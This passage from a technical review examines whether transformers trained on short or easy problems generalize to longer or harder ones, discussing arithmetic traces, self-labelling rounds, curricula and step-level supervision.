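The researchers combined this with a position scheme in which some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens and the others receive no position signal. Models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits got 98% of 100-digit sums right. Accuracy was 97% for multiplying a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number. Results at longer lengths varied a good deal between training runs.

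In these tests, the model read only the most recent 500 tokens and dropped everything earlier, including the original question. This works because each character the model writes depends on text about one line back, which is roughly 200 tokens in a 100-digit sum.

### Keeping the state exact

Steps can also be local in a grid, where each cell's next value depends only on the cells next to it. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, multiplies two binary numbers this way. The digits of one number label the rows of a table and the digits of the other label the columns, with a 1 wherever the row's digit and the column's digit are both 1. At each step, the contents of the table slide diagonally towards the first column, which resolves its carries as they arrive.

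Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to predict one step of this process from random intermediate stages of 2-bit to 6-bit multiplications. After each step, the method rounds every cell to a whole number, so small errors can't build up. The network got every test product right, for numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

The values in the table don't grow with the problem. A cell in the first column holds the sum of a remainder, a carry and an arrival, each at most 1, so it never exceeds 3. Other cells hold 0 or 1. By this count, about 5,000 patterns of neighbouring cells are possible away from the edges of the table, few enough to check as Cai and colleagues did. Wei instead tested random pairs of numbers, 50 at each of the larger sizes.

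Wei also trained five other networks, including transformers, on the same single steps from the same table. Like Wei's network, they all predicted those steps perfectly in training, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat the step on larger tables. Wei's network takes only neighbouring cells as input, so a larger table gives it no new kinds of input, whereas a transformer attends to the whole table, so the table's size affects its input at every step.

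### Does writing the state more often help?

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 by naming one operation at a time ("subtract 10 from both sides"). Some versions of the model also wrote out the current equation (the state) after every operation, while others wrote it after every few operations or never.

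The model that wrote the state every time got 97.3% of answers right. The model that listed operations without any states got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a model that answered directly. Extra training text doesn't explain the difference, because the first model's accuracy was nearly the same when the researchers cut its training examples by about half to match the number of tokens.

The model that always wrote the state also stayed about equally accurate as problems got longer, while models that seldom wrote it quickly became less accurate. But its accuracy dropped beyond 12 operations, the length of the longest training problems. One likely reason is that longer problems have longer states. An equation that takes 15 operations to solve is longer than any the model had trained on, so its first few states are unfamiliar.

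Nadgir and colleagues also replaced a state in a correct trace with one from a different problem. Models that wrote out the state often simplified the new equation correctly and largely ignored what came before it. This is direct evidence that their next step depended on the latest state, as the reduction argument requires.

Always writing the state also made the models fragile. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which doesn't change the solution as long as the model undoes it. With a 20% chance of replacement at each operation, the model that always wrote the state got 333 problems right, against 473 for the model that never did. The first model tended to carry an error in one state into all the later ones. The second model's advantage came partly from answers that didn't follow from its written steps, which made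 up as much as 35% of its correct answers under these disturbances, compared with at most 3% for the first. The random operations also produce equations that an ordinary solution wouldn't contain, so the first model's losses may be another failure of coverage.

A separate experiment suggests that the state has to be visible in the text. Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which a few recent tokens determine what can come next. The number of training examples needed for such sequences grows only in proportion to the number of distinct steps, and short sequences can contain every step. The researchers then relabelled the tokens with a different code for each block of positions. The underlying rules stayed the same, but the transformers needed more examples, as if each block had its own rules.

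Large models already keep much of the information they need in their recent text. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B, without retraining, read only the question and its most recent tokens. It kept 75% of its normal accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on school word problems, 400 on competition mathematics and 900 on graduate-level science questions. Its correct traces were more than 990, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens long, respectively. When it read the same number of randomly chosen earlier tokens instead of the most recent ones, it kept 0%, 2% and 27%. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Aghajohari and colleagues that also found that reasoning models stay accurate when they read only the question and recent text.

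### How small should a step be?

Smaller steps are easier to cover, and models that learn them generalize better. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained small transformers on traces with some steps randomly deleted. The more steps the traces kept, the better the models did on new lengths. For counting the routes along a path, accuracy on new lengths was 81% with full traces and 21% with direct answers. The researchers also recommend copying the items a step needs next to it. But they trained on paths of length 20 and 40 and tested on length 30, so the result shows generalization between known lengths and is weak evidence about harder problems.

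The cost of small steps is that there are more of them. Suppose a model adds two 60-digit numbers after training on 100,000 steps with random digits. Assume the worst case, in which it always fails on a state it has never seen, and that it also slips at a fixed rate on familiar ones:

| Columns per step | Steps | Share of states never seen | Sums solved, slip rate 0.01% | Sums solved, slip rate 1% |
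|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | about 0 | 99.4% | 55% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.7% | 81% | 60% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | about 0 | about 0 |

A model that rarely makes random errors should take the smallest steps, but one that makes them often does slightly better with two columns at a time, because it has half as many chances to make one. Majority voting removes random errors but not failures on unseen states, so it favours small steps.

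The length of the trace also matters, and copying the whole state on every line makes it grow with the square of the problem's length. The Turing Program for a 50-digit sum takes about 4,300 characters, and the one for a 100-digit sum takes about 16,000. To get 98% of the 100-digit sums right, the model can make only about one mistake in 800,000 characters, if its mistakes are spread evenly. A literal Turing machine's trace would be far longer. With the two 100-digit numbers side by side, the machine would have to cross about 100 cells to reach the matching digit and then come back, for every column. That would take about 20,000 lines, or at least four million characters.

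### What the designer has to supply

All of these methods need someone who already knows the procedure. Cai and colleagues compare the network with a correct program, and tags and Turing Programs require correct traces for training. Anyone with such a program could run it instead. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that learning a known procedure may still give a model internal representations that are useful for other tasks. They leave open whether a model trained on many inductive procedures would apply the same approach to a new one.

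The finite check fails when the states can't be listed. Cai and colleagues point out that a program reading images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech could receive a practically unlimited number of different inputs, and they leave that case to future work. In a written argument, even the state is hard to define, because a half-finished proof may depend on any earlier line and two proofs at the same stage may have no sentence in common.

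Language models can still bring the steps of such work closer to what they depend on. Nadgir and colleagues observe that models working on large codebases or long proofs restate the facts they need, keep notes in a separate document, or hand a subtask to another model and read only its result. But the notes are free text the model writes, so nobody can list them in advance, and a model may leave out something that a later step needs. In the window experiments, Qwen3-14B kept about 90% of its accuracy on school word problems with roughly a tenth of its trace in view, but only 65% on the graduate-level science questions.

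## Can training on easy problems be extended to cover the unfamiliar steps?

If no way of writing a procedure makes every step familiar, the remaining option is to add the unfamiliar steps to the training data, which requires someone to label them. A supervisor who can reliably label only easy problems would make too many mistakes on whole hard problems for their answers to be used in training. Single steps from hard problems may still be usable, because they can be as easy to check as steps from easy problems.

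### Checking one step of a hard problem

Suppose the supervisor makes a mistake in one column out of 200 when adding by hand. They would get only about 78% of fifty-digit sums completely right (0.995⁵⁰), so labels based on their own answers would often be wrong. They could instead check one column of the model's working. If the model has written that column 37 holds 4, 8 and a carry of 1, that the digit to write is 3 and that the carry out is 1, the supervisor only has to check that 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. Their label for that column would be right 99.5% of the time, even in a sum of 5,000 digits.

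A complete check also compares the carry of 1 with what the model wrote for column 36, and confirms that the 4 and the 8 come from column 37 of the question. Finding that column is tedious but possible if you mark off the digits in groups of ten. If every column passes, the whole sum is right, by the same induction as in the reduction argument.

The coverage bound shows how much these labels could help. Let *q* be the share of training steps that come from correct traces of hard instances. No step input can then be more than 1/*q* times as common on hard instances as in training, so C is 1/*q* and δ is 0. With T = 50 and ε = 0.00001, as in the earlier example:

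| Share of training steps from hard instances | C | δ | Bound on the chance of any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0.001 |

However, ε now includes errors on the hard steps too. If they make up 1% of training and the model fails on all of them, ε is 0.01 and the bound is useless. The labels make it possible for the model to learn the hard steps but don't guarantee that it will.

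Some steps are much harder to check. Suppose line 180 of a proof divides both sides of (x − y)(x + y) = 2z(x − y) by x − y to get x + y = 2z. The algebra takes a few seconds to confirm, but the division is valid only if x and y are different. That may depend on a case the proof excluded at line 12, and on whether line 95 reused y for something else. A supervisor who reads only line 180 could approve a division by zero.

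Restating the condition where it is needed ("x ≠ y, from line 12") can fix this, because the supervisor then has to check only one earlier line. This works when a step depends on a few facts that the trace can cite. It doesn't work for a step like "these four studies point the same way, so the effect is probably real". There, the supervisor has to judge whether each study was described fairly and whether any of them share data, which is most of the work of judging the whole argument. A step can also be valid without making progress. In column addition, the only valid next step is the right one, but a proof can continue correctly for pages without getting closer to its conclusion.

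*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about research that is hard to judge in this way. It describes online learning, in which a model keeps training on the data it encounters in use, as a promising way to maintain performance when that data differs from the original training data. But online learning still needs a label, some signal of whether each piece of work was good.

### Letting the model label slightly harder problems

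The model can also label the harder problems itself. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of one to sixteen digits, with all numbers written units digit first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers together with the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly without receiving a correct label for any sum longer than sixteen digits.

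The method relies on the model being able to solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on. A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits usually gets 17-digit sums right, so most of its labels for the next round are correct. Starting from the units digit also keeps each step small, so longer sums contain more steps of the same kind, at later positions in the text.

When a model writes the leading digit of a sum first, it must again work out long carries in a single step. In this order, starting from ten digits, the model's accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Most of its wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

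That figure is weak evidence of how well the model handles long carries. About 6% of random 70-digit sums contain three or more adjacent columns that total nine, but only about 0.6% contain four or more. A model could fail on every sum with a run of four or more and still score above 98%. The sums the model labelled for itself were also random, so they rarely included such runs.

Multiplication is a better test because its intermediate steps get longer as the numbers do. The model wrote out partial products and running totals, which have up to 10 digits for two five-digit numbers and up to 18 for two nine-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues began with numbers of up to five digits and lengthened one number at a time. Without filtering, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds.

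They then trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. With both filters, the models were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers by round 7 and on nine-digit numbers by round 31. Training on easy problems did extend to larger values inside a step here, but the models needed correct traces in a suitable format to start from.

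### How wrong labels build up

Lee and colleagues call the usual failure an "error avalanche". The model mislabels some problems, trains on the wrong labels, and then mislabels more of the slightly longer problems in the next round. Whether this gets out of hand depends on how many new errors each old one causes. Suppose a model trained on perfect labels would mislabel 0.5% of problems at the next length, and each wrong label in one round causes *k* additional wrong labels in the next:

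| *k* | Wrong labels in round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 13% | 93% |

Filtering helps because it removes wrong labels before the model trains on them. When Lee and colleagues deliberately inserted wrong labels, the model tolerated them up to a threshold, and then its performance collapsed. Plausible mistakes, such as a dropped digit or a digit off by one, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. The model tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5.

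The model's accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had mislabelled fell over later rounds of retraining, because it was learning its own wrong answers. Voting removes mistakes that differ between models but keeps any that most of them share. All the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues tested for averaging failed on sums with long carries, so a vote among them would have approved wrong labels for those sums.

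The maze experiments bear directly on labelling steps. Each maze was a tree of 30 numbered points, and the model had to write out the path between two of them. Training began with paths of up to nine moves. Without a filter, the method broke down as the paths grew, but with a vote among three models as the filter, it reached paths of 30 moves.

Lee and colleagues also tried filtering the paths with a program. Checking that every move followed a real connection in the maze worked much better than checking only that the path ended at the right point. Voting did about as well as the program. Checking a move means looking up one connection in the list, which is no harder in a path of 30 moves than in a path of three.

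A supervisor without correct answers to the harder problems will find it harder to decide how much to increase the difficulty in each round. Lee and colleagues reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 by choosing the next problems according to the model's accuracy on test sets, but measuring that accuracy requires those answers. They acknowledge this and add that difficulty is hard to define in ordinary mathematics or language tasks.

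### A few long examples

If the supervisor can obtain some correct answers to hard problems, perhaps by checking them step by step, a small number may be enough. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones, writing the whole answer at once. The models failed completely on seven-digit numbers. But when the training set of 5,000 included 50 products of 35-digit numbers, a method the researchers call "priming", the model got close to 100% right at both lengths. Training first on short products and then only on long ones required about 1,000 long examples, and the model forgot how to do the short ones.

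The number of long examples needed grew slowly, from about 30 for a training set of 1,000 to about 100 for one of 100,000. With fewer than 25 long examples in the training set of 5,000, the model didn't learn the long products.

Priming helped only with the lengths that the researchers included. A model primed with 35-digit numbers learned no other new length, and one primed with only even lengths could not handle odd lengths. A model primed with 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35 got more than 95% right at every length. Similarly, training Neural GPUs on long carries in 2016 extended their range only to about the length of the carries added. A supervisor can therefore use a modest number of examples to prepare a model for hard instances they can foresee, but this helps little with anything longer. These models wrote no intermediate steps, so the results might differ for a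 chain of thought.

### Putting the easy problems first

A curriculum presents training examples in order of difficulty. The order doesn't change which steps the training set contains, so a curriculum alone adds no coverage, but it may help a model learn steps that build on one another.

Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small models in four stages: addition and subtraction, the multiplication table, multiplication of longer numbers, and long division. In the last stage, the models used a scratchpad to work out the quotient one digit at a time. The best model got 260 of 300 divisions by a single-digit number right (86.7%). An earlier curriculum, in which models used the division scratchpad to guess large multiples, had reached 4%.

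Those two figures come from different tests, and the 4% is one correct answer out of 25. The new model got 56% on that small test, which is still a large improvement. Kasliwal did not train a model on the new scratchpad without the curriculum, so it is unclear how much the ordering contributed.

The staged training did not extend to longer sums. The model got 93.4% of sums of up to three digits right and 0 of 486 sums of four-digit numbers. Its multiplication and division examples contained four- and five-digit numbers, but it had never practised an addition with a thousands column. Tokenization is another possible explanation, because the model read many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens but four-digit numbers in irregular pieces. Kasliwal used only one random seed.

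Multiplication failed because of the size of one step. For 983 · 43, the model worked out all six partial products correctly and then had to add them in one line:

```
36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992
```

The right total is 42,269. The model could reliably add two numbers but not six at once. Kasliwal suggests adding them in pairs, which changes the procedure, not the order of training, but has not tested this.

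A curriculum can also undo earlier learning. When training continued for another 20,000 steps, the data file started again from the addition stage, and the model's accuracy on single-digit division fell from 86.7% to 0%. The standard remedy is to mix examples from every stage into each batch, but Kasliwal didn't try it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested curricula in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. Its tasks were Blocksworld, Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and competition mathematics. On problems outside the training distribution, the results depended on the schedule:

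| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mix of difficulties | 5.3% | 9.2% | 25.7% |
| Easy-to-hard schedule, one setting | 7.3% | 7.3% | 26.5% |
| Easy-to-hard schedule, another setting | 0.7% | 19.2% | 27.6% |

Neither setting helped much across all three tasks, and accuracy outside the training distribution stayed low. Larger Blocksworld problems mostly require more moves of the same kind, with more blocks to keep track of, so the low score there isn't due to new rules. But the scores are for whole answers, so they can't separate the effect of unfamiliar steps from that of accumulated errors.

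### Evaluators trained on easy problems

A trained evaluator could take over labelling hard steps. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* used competition mathematics problems with official difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Models saw solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The researchers trained one kind of evaluator to judge whether the final answer was right and another to judge whether each step was, and they also combined the two.

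One use of an evaluator is to weight the votes when a model answers the same question many times. This beat an ordinary majority vote, and by a wider margin on the hard problems. Another is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, including on hard questions for which there is no known answer. For models with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
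| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the step evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Imitating better solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the step evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The best overall accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier method trained on every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the gains on them amount to about seven more correct answers in the first comparison and three in the second, which could be chance.

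The levels are human ratings, and a level 5 problem may need an idea that no level 3 problem contains, or just more algebra. The study's results don't distinguish these cases, although its data could have helped. One of its two training sets includes human judgements of individual steps, and the researchers used only the part from levels 1 to 3. They could have compared the evaluator's accuracy on single steps from easy and hard problems, but they assessed it mainly by how much it improved final answers.

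### Reinforcement learning on mixed difficulties

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines labelled easy problems with harder ones that the model labels itself. The training set had 2,000 easy problems with labels and 18,000 harder ones without. After training on the easy problems, the model answered each hard one several times. If all its answers agreed, that answer became the label. If they disagreed slightly, the model reconsidered them and chose one. The method left the most uncertain problems for a later round.

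For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 32.6% to 40.3% after three rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning with labels for the full data set reached 35.7%. On the hardest test, a set of 30 competition problems, correct answers rose from two to four.

Requiring agreement favours problems the model can already solve, so it may leave out those with unfamiliar steps. It also lets in wrong answers that the model gives consistently, which could happen when a problem contains a step the model usually gets wrong, as in Checkers Jumping. Yu and colleagues report accuracy on whole problems, so their results don't show whether new steps were involved.

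*POPE* (2026) found that mixing easy and hard problems in training mainly speeds up progress on the easy ones and often stalls or degrades progress on the hard ones, even when the two are closely related. This is partly because a model trained by reinforcement learning gets no reward on a problem it never solves. If each of 100 steps fails 5% of the time, an attempt succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and 16 attempts produce at least one success in only about 9% of cases. Rewarding each correct step would give the model something to learn from in nearly every attempt, if someone could check the steps.

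A teacher model can supply that kind of signal. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answer and then trains to match the teacher's predictions for each token. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), this improved students substantially, whether they trained on school problems or on very hard competition problems that the teacher could rarely solve. This suggests that a teacher can give useful supervision even when it can't produce the whole answer. The two groups' average final scores differed by less than two points, so the difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. That would be surprising if the hard problems contained many steps that the easy ones lacked.

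Games allow a more controlled increase in difficulty. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and on MineSweeper, then tested them with more boxes or more mines. Performance fell with every addition, though a method meant to encourage exploration kept a lead of 10 points in the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 in MineSweeper. The rules stay the same, but extra boxes create positions in which one box blocks another, so harder games have both more moves and new situations. Success rates for whole games don't separate the effects of these two changes.

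### Two readings of success on natural tasks

The most encouraging results come from ordinary questions. Hase and colleagues got most of the gain that hard training data gives by using 160 easy examples, or as few as eight in the prompt. On college-level science, school questions for eight-year-olds gave models 57% of that gain, and questions for thirteen-year-olds gave 74%.

One possible explanation, close to Hase and colleagues' own, is that the models' earlier training on general text already covered the steps of the hard questions. Prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format worked less well, so the easy examples did more than show the format. If this explanation is right, the success of the easy examples is evidence about what the models had already read. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that this included the test questions themselves.

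Another reading is that the difficulty labels don't track unfamiliar steps. Hase and colleagues used seven measures of hardness, including school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps, which correlated only weakly with one another. A college question may need one well-known fact, while a long question may need only simple operations. If most "hard" questions contain no unfamiliar steps, success on them doesn't show whether a model can handle step-level distribution shift.

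Their school word problems fit the reduction argument most closely, because hardness there is measured by the number of steps. Easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. Training on easy problems appeared to transfer less well to hard problems here than in the other data sets, although it did as well as training on hard problems when the test included all difficulties. The hard problems mostly require more steps of the same kind. In one eight-step example, the largest calculation is 30,000 + 1,800. The weaker transfer could therefore come from longer traces or accumulated errors, without any unfamiliar arithmetic.

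The interpretation based on earlier training also has a problem, because a model can learn a procedure in one form and fail to use it in another. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the same planning problems as ordinary text, as graphs and as computer code. Solving each problem means finding the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks, some of which can overlap, and the same algorithm works for all three versions. Training models of up to 8 billion parameters on graphs or code did not reliably improve their performance on the text versions.

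A small model trained first on graphs and then on text reached 78.2% on the text problems, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on text alone. The reverse order gave 43.1%. The graph training helped only once the model had also trained on step inputs like those in the test.

Researchers could distinguish the two readings by running the one-step test described earlier on easy and hard problems, before and after training on the easy ones. If earlier training covers the steps, the model should already do well on steps from the hard problems that have no close match among those from the easy ones. If the difficulty labels are at fault, most steps from the hard problems will have such a match. None of these studies reports that comparison.
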